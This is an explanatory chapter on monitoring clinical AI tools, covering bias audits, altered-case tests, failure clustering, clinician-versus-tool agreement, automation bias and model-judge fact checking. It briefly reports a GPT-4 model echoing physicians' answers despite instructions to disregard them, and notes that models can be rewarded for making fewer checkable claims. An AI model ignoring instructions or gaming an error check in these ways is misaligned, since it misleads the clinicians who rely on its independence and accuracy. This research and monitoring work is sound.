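A team can find some failures only by comparing many outputs. If the tool in the earlier example advised 1,000 men and 1,000 women with chest pain, a gap as large as 40% versus 34% would arise by chance about once in 180 times. With 100 of each, a gap that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. A clinical review of a few hundred mixed outputs is therefore very unlikely to reveal the gap. Counting the recommendations in the logs might reveal it, and a program can do that without judging whether each one is right.

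A real gap between groups may have a cause other than a fault in the tool. The women may have been younger or had milder pain. The team can compare patients of similar age and symptoms, but the records may not contain everything that matters. The team also has to choose which groups to compare. If it makes 20 comparisons and investigates any gap that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, it should expect about one false alarm even if the tool treats everyone alike.

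### Changing one detail and running the case again

An *altered-case test* avoids comparing unlike patients. The team takes a case, changes one detail that should not affect the advice, runs both versions through the model and compares the answers. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) includes the instructions its developers used to produce such versions. One was to swap the patient's gender with "no other changes", and another was to use language that made the patient sound less sure.

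A model can give different answers to the same case, so the team must also rerun the original. Normand and colleagues ran their model ten times per patient and got highly consistent scores for only 14% of patients. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* used 32 versions of each of 19 cases, covering every combination of two sexes, two ethnic groupings and two levels each of education, income and insurance, and ran each version 25 times to account for this variation.

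The direction of the changes is also informative. Suppose a team swaps the patient's gender in 200 cases about men and the advice changes in 12 of them, becoming less urgent in ten and more urgent in two. If the swap had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 26 times, which is rare enough to justify running more cases.

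These tests can detect effects too small for a reviewer to notice. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, changing only the patient's stated race and sex. All three models' recommendations changed slightly. For patients labelled Hispanic, GPT-5.4 recommended treatment that was on average 0.052 of a step more invasive, on a five-step scale from monitoring to surgery. Moving about one patient in 19 up one step would produce the same average shift.

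Choosing the unaltered version takes some care. Saravi and colleagues used one version that listed race and sex as "Not stated" and another that left out those fields, and some models' answers differed between the two. The study did not measure whether the recommendations were correct, so it shows that the labels affect the recommendations but not which patients received worse advice.

Physicians can help show whether a detail should matter. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five older models whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to be seen, or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). On versions of the patients' messages with more colourful language, its agreement rate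 fell by 10.1 percentage points.

Colourful or hesitant language could change the medical picture, since a patient who is unsure about having chest pain differs from one who is certain. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict had stayed the same. Averaged over all the alterations, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' results were stable partly because of how the cases were chosen, but the models still changed their advice in cases where the rewriting had made no difference to most physicians.

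An altered-case test only covers the details that someone thinks to alter. To test ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, researchers wrote 60 cases and ran each under 16 conditions, according to UNMC's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the patient's race and gender had no significant effect, but that the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when family or friends played down the symptoms. An increase of that size would raise a 5% chance of less urgent advice to 38%. A team that altered only race and gender would have missed the effect of what family and friends said.

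The team can also miss an effect by measuring the wrong thing. Normand and colleagues added one line to each patient's record giving their ethnicity as White, Asian or Black. The model's average scores were almost identical, at 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471, which is good evidence that it was about equally accurate for each group. But the score counts both missed problems and unnecessary treatments as errors, so it could stay the same if the model undertreated one group and overtreated another.

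### Clustering errors and searching for new ones

When a hospital has thousands of logged outputs and reviewers' comments, software can suggest groups of them for people to examine. Stanford's clusters of queries show what clinicians ask for, but they are less useful for finding kinds of failure. A tool that reverses the order of events may do so in discharge summaries, visit notes and letters, and sorting by task would split those errors across three groups.

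*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by clustering descriptions of what went wrong. For each failure, a language model compares the wrong answer with the right one and describes the error. The software combines this description with the question and groups similar results, much as Stanford's software groups queries. For each group, it then gives a language model a few typical failures, some borderline failures, and the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The contrast helps show which questions the problem affects and which it doesn't. In a clinical tool, for instance, it might show that the tool reverses the order of events only when they fall in different chunks of a long record.

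A hospital could do the same with reviewers' comments, but the clustering method that Huang and colleagues use sets aside cases that fit no group. A clinician should read those cases individually, because they are the most likely to be the first examples of new kinds of error and the Good–Turing estimate depends on them.

ProbeLLM, the system that Huang and colleagues built, also searches for new failures. It writes test questions, checks the model's answers and uses the results to decide what to ask next. In *macro* search it looks for topics unlike those it has already tried, and in *micro* search it makes small changes to an earlier question to see whether the failure recurs. It chooses which earlier question to build on by giving each a score:

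score = failure rate so far + β × √(ln N / n)

Here *n* is the number of times the system has tried building on that question, *N* is the total number of tries in its branch, and β sets how much the system favours questions it has tried less often. Suppose β is 0.5 and *N* is 22. A question that has led to 6 failures in 20 tries scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, while one that has led to none in 2 tries scores 0 + 0.62 = 0.62. The system will try the second question next, since two tries are too few to rule it out.

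Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to test 12 models, starting from questions in five general benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 38% of the tests that started from questions in one benchmark, MMLU. This figure doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, because ProbeLLM deliberately concentrates its tests where failures are common. A hospital that found a new failure mode this way would still have to search its logs or review a random sample to learn how many patients the failure affected.

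A search can also find failures that nobody would think to list. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a case in which a rare word fragment, repeated many times in a patient's notes, triggers biased language in the summary. In their example, simulations then confirm that other summarising tasks have the same fault, and the hospital adds a filter for all of them.

ProbeLLM uses only questions whose answers it can verify, so that a badly written question doesn't count as a failure of the model. A hospital could do the same by using a program to generate records for invented patients from a fixed list of events. For a patient like Mrs Ellis, the list would place apixaban before the bleed. The program could then vary the number of days between them, the order of the notes or the length of the record, and check each summary for the right sequence. It could not check most of the contextual failures in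 the NHS study. For example, whether a frail woman of 80 should restart four heart medicines depends on her prognosis and her wishes, so the program would have no fixed correct answer to check against.

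## Comparing the tool's output with what clinicians decided

When a case has no fixed answer, a hospital can still compare the tool's output with what the clinician did. On 29 March, the language tool attributed Mrs Ellis's breathlessness to her irregular heartbeat and recommended a drug to slow the heart. If her doctor ordered an urgent blood test instead, the mismatch would point to the error without anyone reviewing a sample. But if her doctor prescribed the drug, the log would record that the tool and the clinician agreed, and the error would look like a success.

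The comparison is popular because it takes little extra work. Clinicians already make these decisions and the record system stores them, so a program can compare them with the tool's output for every patient.

### Agreement, acceptance, override and editing

The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the tool's recommendation matches what the clinician decided. A hospital can calculate it even when the clinician never saw the recommendation. The *acceptance rate* is the share of suggestions that clinicians use, and the *override rate* is the share they see but act against. These two rates won't add up to 100% if clinicians leave some suggestions unread, so the log has to record whether a clinician opened each one.

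Agreement is most informative when there are few possible answers, such as whether to refer a patient. Even then, a high rate can mean little. If 95% of patients don't need a referral, a tool that never recommends one will agree with clinicians 95% of the time and miss every patient who needs one. The team should therefore calculate the rate separately for patients clinicians referred and those they didn't.

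Acceptance rates mostly show whether a tool is useful, since a doctor who has already started typing a reply may ignore a good draft. Overrides are more helpful for finding errors, especially if clinicians give a reason. A sudden rise in overrides is a good warning sign. If clinicians normally override 10% of suggestions but override 25% in the week after a vendor's update, the team should rerun its test cases. A fall is as hard to interpret as a fall in complaints, since it may only mean that clinicians are checking less.

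### What the amount of editing measures

A hospital can measure how much clinicians change drafted text before they send or sign it. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated this for replies to patients. Their team at Dartmouth collected 146,000 conversations from a rural health system's patient portal, each a patient's message and a clinician's reply. They set aside about 144,000 for training models and tested drafts on three sets totaling 700 messages. Only one set, of 300 messages, used the replies that clinicians had sent. For the other two, paid clinicians wrote new replies without the usual time pressure.

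A language model compared each draft with the clinician's reply and counted the sentences that the clinician would have to delete or add. Suppose that a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two of them match. The clinician would have to delete eight sentences and add three. The score that Seegmiller and colleagues use then works out as

saving = 1 − (deletions + additions) / (sentences in draft + sentences in reply) = 1 − 11/15 = 27%

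This is the saving compared with deleting the whole draft and starting again. Compared with starting from a blank page, the clinician writes two fewer sentences but has to read ten and delete eight. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Burdick, a family physician who worked on the study, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when clinicians edit less than 30% of the content.

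The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 26%. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was 24%. Clinicians would rewrite each other's messages just as heavily, so heavy editing is weak evidence of error.

Seegmiller and colleagues learned more by comparing the kinds of content in the drafts and the clinicians' replies. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but such questions appeared in only 2% of drafts from three small models used without special instructions or training. Medical assessments appeared in 89% of the drafts and 34% of the clinicians' replies. In one example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft contained a suggestion that her diet might need adjusting to the drug, whereas the physician asked whether she could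 be pregnant. A single draft without a question may be reasonable, but a model whose drafts hardly ever contain one has a failure mode that is obvious from the totals.

The number of edits is a poor guide to how serious an error was. Mrs Ellis's doctor could correct the order of the apixaban and the bleed by changing a couple of words, but might change fifty to make a letter sound warmer. For this reason, *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* calls edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into another, a superficial measure.

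That study also suggests that clinicians' decisions to use or discard drafts are better at revealing obvious errors than subtle ones. Stanford clinicians used only 132 of 1,570 drafts, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similarly low uptake in other live pilots. A model judge counted 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians seem to reject many of the worst drafts. Discarded drafts more often had obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name, while a larger share of the errors in used drafts were subtle, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care. This pattern would be expected if clinicians discard drafts when they notice errors, but the used drafts contained only 36 errors, so the figures for particular kinds of error rest on very few cases.

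Clinicians who edit carefully can remove many errors. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. An edit count would show that the reviewers had made many changes, but not which errors they had left in.

### When the clinician is wrong

Agreement is a good measure of accuracy only if the clinician's decision is a good reference standard. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) tested this at a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group. Before each video visit, software from the company K Health asked the patient roughly 25 questions by chat, then suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The software combined fixed rules with machine-learning models other than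 language models, but the problem with the reference standard is the same.

The software's advice matched the physician's decisions in 262 of 461 visits, or 56.8%. Agreement on each item could be much higher, because a visit counted as a match only if the diagnosis, prescriptions, tests, urgent referrals and other referrals all agreed. If each of these five items matched independently in 90% of visits, all five would match in only 59%.

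Zeltzer and colleagues asked experienced physicians to rate the software's advice and the treating physicians' decisions. The raters preferred the software's advice in 20.8% of all visits and the physician's decisions in 11.3%, and rated them equal in the rest. So where the quality differed, they rated the physician's decision worse about two times in three. Common reasons were that the physician had omitted a test or prescribed an antibiotic for a viral infection. A hospital that treated its physicians as always right would have counted the software as wrong in all 43.2% of visits where the two differed.

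Some disagreements arose because patients told the physician things on video that they had left out of the chat or that contradicted what they had written. The software could not have taken this information into account. A monitoring team can identify these cases only if it logged the tool's input.

The results may overstate how well the software performed. The raters could tell which advice came from it, K Health funded the study, and K Health employees took part in the rating. Zeltzer and colleagues also excluded 133 visits in which the software's confidence was too low for it to give full advice. The raters often disagreed, and 114 of the 199 mismatched visits needed a third opinion. But a hospital could not safely treat the physicians' decisions as the right answer unless blinded raters scored them much higher.

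Zeltzer and colleagues also had the raters check 85 visits chosen at random from the 262 in which the software and the physician agreed. Many teams would skip this step to save time, and would miss any error that the software and the physician had both made.

### When the clinician follows the tool

Even a very good clinician is a poor reference standard after reading the tool's answer. In the simulated inbox study mentioned earlier (Biro and colleagues, 2025), 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed the errors in each of those four drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician dealt with all four. Afterward, 75% of them agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% that they were trustworthy.

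Four of the 18 drafts were flawed, an error rate of 22%. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed ones, so a hospital that counted only the errors the physicians corrected would have estimated a rate of about 7%.

Training in how language models fail does not solve this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% in both groups chose to consult them, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

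Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores cover all six cases and the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three cases with errors, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those three.

The trial had no group that worked without GPT-4o, so we can't conclude from the gap in scores that the physicians copied the errors. Correct advice may have raised one group's scores, while the other group rejected the false advice and did about as well as it would have done alone. Whether physicians copy or reject a wrong answer matters for monitoring, because a rejection will appear in the log as a disagreement, while copying will raise the agreement rate. The physicians in the trial probably did some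 of both, but the gap in scores can't show how much.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to separating the two. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients who had deliberately difficult cases. A diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4o ran during every consultation, but the physicians saw its suggestions in only about half, chosen at random.

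When the assistant was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 55.8% of cases if they could see its suggestions and in 38.8% if they could not. Most of the matches were therefore errors that physicians would have made anyway. Dividing the 17-point difference by the 61.2% of cases in which physicians would not have matched on their own suggests that they followed the assistant in about 28% of those cases. This estimate is very uncertain because the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. At least one author is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

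An earlier experiment with breast X-rays found a stronger effect. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Compared with correct suggestions, wrong ones thus reduced the share of correct ratings by three-quarters among inexperienced readers and by 45% among very experienced readers. Both reductions probably overstate copying somewhat, because the correct suggestions will have helped readers too.

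Some evidence from real care also points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, tested whether a classification program could detect from physicians' notes which physicians had received help from a chatbot called PreA. The program did little better than guessing, and notes written with and without PreA did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot wholesale. But if they copied a serious error into one note in 100, the two sets of notes would still look almost identical. They would also look similar if the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway.

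Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trial design with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All the physicians could consult the model's recommendations, which contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but it received both kinds of warning, so the trial can't separate their effects. A hospital that adopts the traffic light should also record its colour, because an override after a red light partly reflects the other three models' judgement and is weaker evidence of what the clinician would have decided alone.

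### When the model follows the clinician

Clinicians can also influence the model's output. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with them on a diagnosis. Some physicians read the model's analysis first. The others wrote their own answers first and pasted them into the model along with the case, which the model was supposed to analyse independently.

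Everett and colleagues then examined 58 cases, 29 from each group. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 1 of the 29 cases (3%) where the model answered first, and in 14 of the 29 (48%) where it answered second. The model sometimes drew on the physician's answers even when explicitly instructed to disregard them. Everett and colleagues planned this analysis only after the trial, and the sample is small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

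This can happen without anyone pasting in an answer if the tool reads the health record. Suppose Mrs Ellis's doctor writes "breathless, probably due to AF" (atrial fibrillation) in the chart and then asks the tool for the likely cause. The tool may repeat the diagnosis in the note. The doctor would feel reassured by what looked like a second opinion, and the hospital would log another case of agreement. To detect this, a team can rerun a sample of such cases without the doctor's latest note and see whether the answers change.

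### Counting errors in pairs

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes a *paired-error audit* to measure how often clinicians and a model fail on the same cases. Clinicians first judge a set of cases without help. The model then answers the same cases from the same information, and reviewers score both against a reference standard. A *shared error* is a case that both the clinician and the model get wrong.

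In an invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong in 8% of cases, the model alone is wrong in 6%, both are wrong in 1.5%, and both are right in 84.5%. If the clinician and the model give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, they agree in 84.5% + 1.5% = 86% of cases. The model is wrong in 7.5% of cases, and comparing its answers with the clinician's misses a fifth of those errors because the two agree.

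Now suppose the hospital shows clinicians the model's answers, and they copy half of the errors that only the model would have made. Another 3% of cases become shared errors. Agreement rises to 89%, although the model is exactly as accurate as before, and the comparison now misses 60% of the model's errors.

Clinicians will presumably copy some correct answers too, so the last row of the table assumes that the model's answers lead them to correct half of the errors that only they would have made.

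| | Only clinician wrong | Only model wrong | Both wrong | Agreement rate | Model errors hidden | Clinicians' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians work alone | 8% | 6% | 1.5% | 86% | 20% | 9.5% |
| They copy half of the model-only errors | 8% | 3% | 4.5% | 89% | 60% | 12.5% |
| They also correct half of their own errors | 4% | 3% | 4.5% | 93% | 60% | 8.5% |

The tool makes care worse in the second row and slightly better in the third. The agreement rate rises in both, so a hospital can't tell from a rise whether the tool is helping. The assumption that clinicians copy half of the errors is within the range of the experiments, which suggest about 28% for the Spanish physicians and at most 45% to 75% for the mammogram readers.

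Shared errors are likely to be more common than chance would predict. If the clinician's errors (9.5% of cases) and the model's (7.5%) were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). The 1.5% in the example is 2.1 times that. A mix of easy and hard cases could explain this by itself. Suppose that one case in ten is hard, that clinicians get 50% of hard cases and 5% of easy ones wrong, and that the model gets 25% of hard cases and 5.6% of easy ones wrong. Even if neither influences the other, both will be wrong in 12.5% of hard cases and 0.28% of easy ones, or 1.5% of all cases.

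Software engineers have seen the same thing. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment that ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million tests each. Different versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

In the urgent care study, which involved real patients, raters judged the software's advice inadequate or potentially harmful in 13.9% of visits and the physician's decisions in 20.7%. Both were poor in 5.4% of visits, compared with the 2.9% expected if their errors were independent. So the physician also decided poorly in 39% of the visits where the software gave poor advice. Comparing the two would not hide all of these errors, since they could be wrong in different ways. Some physicians may also have read the advice. But 39% is nearly twice the share in the invented example.

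### How large an audit has to be

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital should reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. If the confidence interval includes that limit, the hospital would have to review more cases or restrict how clinicians use the model. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass this test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

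Small audits nearly always fail because shared errors are rare. At the error rates in the example, about seven in 1,000 cases would have shared errors if errors were independent, and the limit is between eight and nine. An audit of 1,000 cases would have to find no more than two for the whole confidence interval to fall below the limit. The raters in the urgent care study spent about 20 minutes on each case, and at that pace 20,000 cases would take one reviewer almost 6,700 hours.

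Few hospitals could do this, and most don't need to prove independence. They would get more use from a rough estimate of the share of the model's errors that agreement would hide. An audit of 1,000 cases would take about 330 hours. If it found that clinicians had also made 15 of the model's 75 errors, the estimate would be between 13% and 30%. The audit would be much less informative about serious harm, because if 1% of cases involved it, the sample would contain only about ten of them.

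After launch, the easiest way to look for hidden errors is to review a random sample of cases in which the clinician and the tool agreed. In the example, 1.7% of those cases contain an error when clinicians work alone (1.5 out of 86), and 5.1% do when they copy half of the model-only errors (4.5 out of 89). A random sample of 300 would contain about five errors in the first situation and 15 in the second. Reviewers should see the case before the answer, because otherwise they may follow the tool too.

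### Recording the clinician's judgement first

Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement in every case before they see the model's. The hospital can then compare the model's output with an independent decision, and see what the model changed by comparing the clinician's first and final answers. When Everett and colleagues did this, the scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the model's analysis and fell in 12. An agreement rate based only on the final answers would have counted many cases in both groups as successes.

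Having physicians answer before they see the model's analysis has drawbacks. Physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case on average, though that difference could have been due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds when Everett and colleagues excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. Six of the 43 physicians told to answer first did not do so, even with a member of the research team on hand. The group that answered first also scored 8.9 points lower on the diagnosis and next steps than the group that read the model's analysis first, so answering first may be slightly worse for patients even though it is better for monitoring.

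A busy doctor who has to enter a judgement before seeing each of the tool's answers may start typing the first thing that comes to mind. Asking for a judgement in only one in 20 cases, chosen at random, would reduce the burden and might produce more careful responses. But in the other 19, clinicians would have no judgement of their own to protect them from following the tool. Sampling is a reasonable choice for a hospital that mainly wants to measure errors, while one that worries more about automation bias has a reason to ask every time. In either case, the software must keep the clinician's judgement out of the model's input, because the model may echo it.

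### Running the tool unseen

A hospital can also run the tool on live cases and hide its answers from clinicians, so the answers can't influence their decisions or take up their time. The hospital can do this before launch, but the contract has to allow it, so Amoei and colleagues advise buyers to demand the right to such a trial and access to the logs.

However, patients don't benefit from the tool during the trial, and someone still has to judge the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. The team must also decide in advance what to do if a hidden answer contains an urgent warning that the clinician missed. A trial with hidden answers also can't show how clinicians will behave once they see them, so Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating the audit while clinicians are using the model.

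After launch, the hospital could keep hiding the tool's answers in a random share of cases, as Cusacovich and colleagues did in their simulation. If clinicians agree with the tool more often when they see its answers, they are following it. A program can make this comparison without expert review, but it needs many cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 86% to 89%, the hospital would need about 1,900 cases in each group, compared with about 300 for a rise to 93%. Experts would then have to review some of the cases to find out whether clinicians were copying correct answers or errors.

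Neither remedy works well for chart summaries, because a doctor who reads one makes no separate decision about what it should say. If the doctor wrote a summary before opening the tool's version, that would take all the time the tool was supposed to save. Later treatment decisions, like patients' outcomes, are only weak evidence of how good a summary was.

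## Checking every output with another model

A second language model can check a chart summary by comparing it with the chart. This model judge can read every output, including those nobody rated or sampled, which clinicians don't have time to do. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), three clinicians decided whether each of 13,290 statements from hospital summaries agreed with the patient's notes. This took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary with 28 statements, the median for the AI-written summaries in the study.

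### One statement at a time

Chung and colleagues used the labels to test VeriFact, a program that does the same job in five steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into statements that each make one claim, such as "Gastroscopy showed a healing ulcer".
2. The same model splits the patient's notes into single facts, and the program stores them in a searchable database.
3. For each statement, the program retrieves up to 50 facts that are closest to it in meaning or wording.
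4. The model compares the statement with those facts, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.
5. The program adds up the labels and summarises the reasons.

"Not addressed" roughly corresponds to a hallucination. "Not supported" covers inaccuracies, but also statements that are only partly right.

In one example, VeriFact split the summary of a 77-year-old man's hospital stay into 30 statements and labelled 27 of them supported. One of the other three was that doctors had put in a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse, but nurses had recorded in their notes that the tube was for a procedure. A busy reader would probably have accepted the false reason.

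Splitting the text can also hide an error. Mrs Ellis's summary said that she came to hospital with bleeding and started apixaban afterwards. If the model splits this into "Mrs Ellis came to hospital with bleeding" and "Mrs Ellis started apixaban", the record supports both statements, and the check misses the error in their order. Splitting can create errors too. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions that they had ruled out, and the model matched a test with the wrong condition, stating that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eye.

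The search for evidence matters even more. When VeriFact retrieved only five facts per statement, its best version agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 70.9% of single-claim statements, compared with 88.8% when it retrieved 50. If the search misses the only note that confirms a true statement, the statement looks unsupported.

Even the order of the facts can change a verdict. In one case, VeriFact checked a statement that a patient was confused because he had taken Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. In their notes, his doctors mostly attributed the confusion to infection. VeriFact labelled the statement "not supported" when it listed seven retrieved facts by relevance, but "supported" when it listed the same seven by date. For the second verdict, it cited the fact that he had taken the pill, which didn't show that the pill had caused the confusion.

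### How VeriFact compares with clinicians

VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on at most 88.8% of single claims from AI-written summaries and 92.7% of whole sentences, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% and 84.7%. A majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single clinician is. Chung and colleagues suggest, based on these figures, that VeriFact may check facts better than the average clinician, but a fairer test would compare each clinician with the consensus of the others.

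Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how many errors a checker finds, because most statements are true. When at least one of the three clinicians marked an individual claim from an AI-written summary as not supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. That is about what a two-to-one split would produce, since only one of the three pairs agrees. The reference standard is therefore least reliable for the statements that may be errors, which are the ones a checker is meant to find.

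Some checkers cost less to run because they use small models that score whether one text follows logically from another. In a study of clinical-trial summaries, *Faithful by Design* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.058) between these scores and the unsupported claims that a human annotator marked. The reported p-value implies that the study used only about 50 summaries, so a modest correlation is still possible. But the correlation is probably weak, because a plausible invented claim that contradicts nothing in the source can get a normal score.

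### ChatEHR's 2.33 unsupported claims

Shah and colleagues adapted VeriFact to check ChatEHR's summaries. Their version cuts each summary into overlapping 500-character pieces and, for each one, retrieves up to 200 similar pieces of the patient's record. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then decides whether the record supports every clinically relevant fact in that piece of the summary and explains its decision in one or two sentences. A second prompt sorts the unsupported facts in those explanations into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

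In a pilot in July 2025, the checker found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary across 447 summaries. A manual review showed that most errors involved the order of events, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, or misread plans of care. After the launch, the average was 2.33 (0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies), based on a 10% sample of conversations from 9 September to 1 December. The 1,649 sampled conversations contained 2,387 outputs, including 719 summaries. If the sample was typical, ChatEHR wrote about 7,100 summaries with 16,600 unsupported claims in those twelve weeks.

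The reliability of these figures depends on the checker, and Shah and colleagues report no test of its accuracy. Their appendices give its prompts and settings, but clinicians validated only the task-type labels. VeriFact's results don't apply to the Stanford version because it uses a different model and checks longer pieces of text.

The count could be too low, because an explanation of one or two sentences may not list every error in a piece. It could also be too high, because the Stanford prompt treats a fact as unsupported if it follows from the record only with outside knowledge. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that judges inflate error rates when they count reasonable medical inferences as hallucinations. VeriFact's prompt is more lenient, and includes an example in which a very weak heartbeat on a scan supports the statement that a patient has severe heart disease. If a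 record gave a haemoglobin of 8.9 without comment and the summary called the patient anaemic, VeriFact might accept the statement while the Stanford checker counted an error.

The count also covers only 30% of the sampled outputs. The other 1,668 included answers to questions such as whether a patient had recently had chemotherapy, where a wrong "no" could harm the patient. Some of the 1,668 were probably summaries too, because the software sorted requests by their wording. It treated "Summarize this patient's medical history" as a request for a summary, but "What is this patient's medical history?" as a question. The sorting prompt also gives a request for a discharge summary as an example of text classification. This looks like a numbering mistake, but it may have kept some discharge summaries out of the count.

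The checker also doesn't look for faulty conclusions. The advice to slow Mrs Ellis's heart rested on facts that her record supports, as did many of the contextual failures in the NHS medication reviews. The checker doesn't count omissions either, which matters if a hospital uses the error count to choose a model. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) points out that favouring summaries with fewer detected errors can reward a model for making fewer checkable claims. A hospital should at least divide the number of errors by the number of statements.

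### Looking for what is missing

Model judges are bad at detecting when a note leaves something out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error, and tested whether judges scored the flawed note lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, eight judge designs achieved 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the question and taking votes among judges did not make detection of omissions good enough to use.

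Fox and colleagues say the judge has trouble catching omissions because an omission leaves no text to examine. Physicians don't seem to have the same trouble, since in an earlier study with planted errors they caught omissions about as often as other errors.

A model that checks outputs can agree with human annotators on most verdicts and still miss errors. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which a model agreed with human annotators on 89% of verdicts about missing content in answers to medical questions. If the annotators found missing content in 11% of the answers, a model that never flagged anything would also have agreed with them 89% of the time.

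Fox and colleagues got better results by reversing VeriFact's procedure. Their software first lists the facts in the consultation transcript, then checks whether each one appears in the note. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt telling the model to do both steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively, at about a tenth of the cost per note. Both methods still missed most omissions. They did especially badly when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section left out a finding but the conclusion mentioned it.

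For some omissions, a hospital may not need a model to make the list. If allergies are in a structured part of the record, a program can take "penicillin" from Mrs Ellis's allergy list and have the judge check only whether the summary mentions it. This works only for information that someone has decided every summary must contain.

### Comparing message drafts with past replies

A draft reply to a patient may contain advice or questions that no chart can confirm. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, a Stanford paper, therefore gave its judge up to five similar past messages, together with the replies that clinicians had sent. The software searched for messages to the same physician and department. A physician reviewed 56 searches and found 86% of the retrieved messages helpful.

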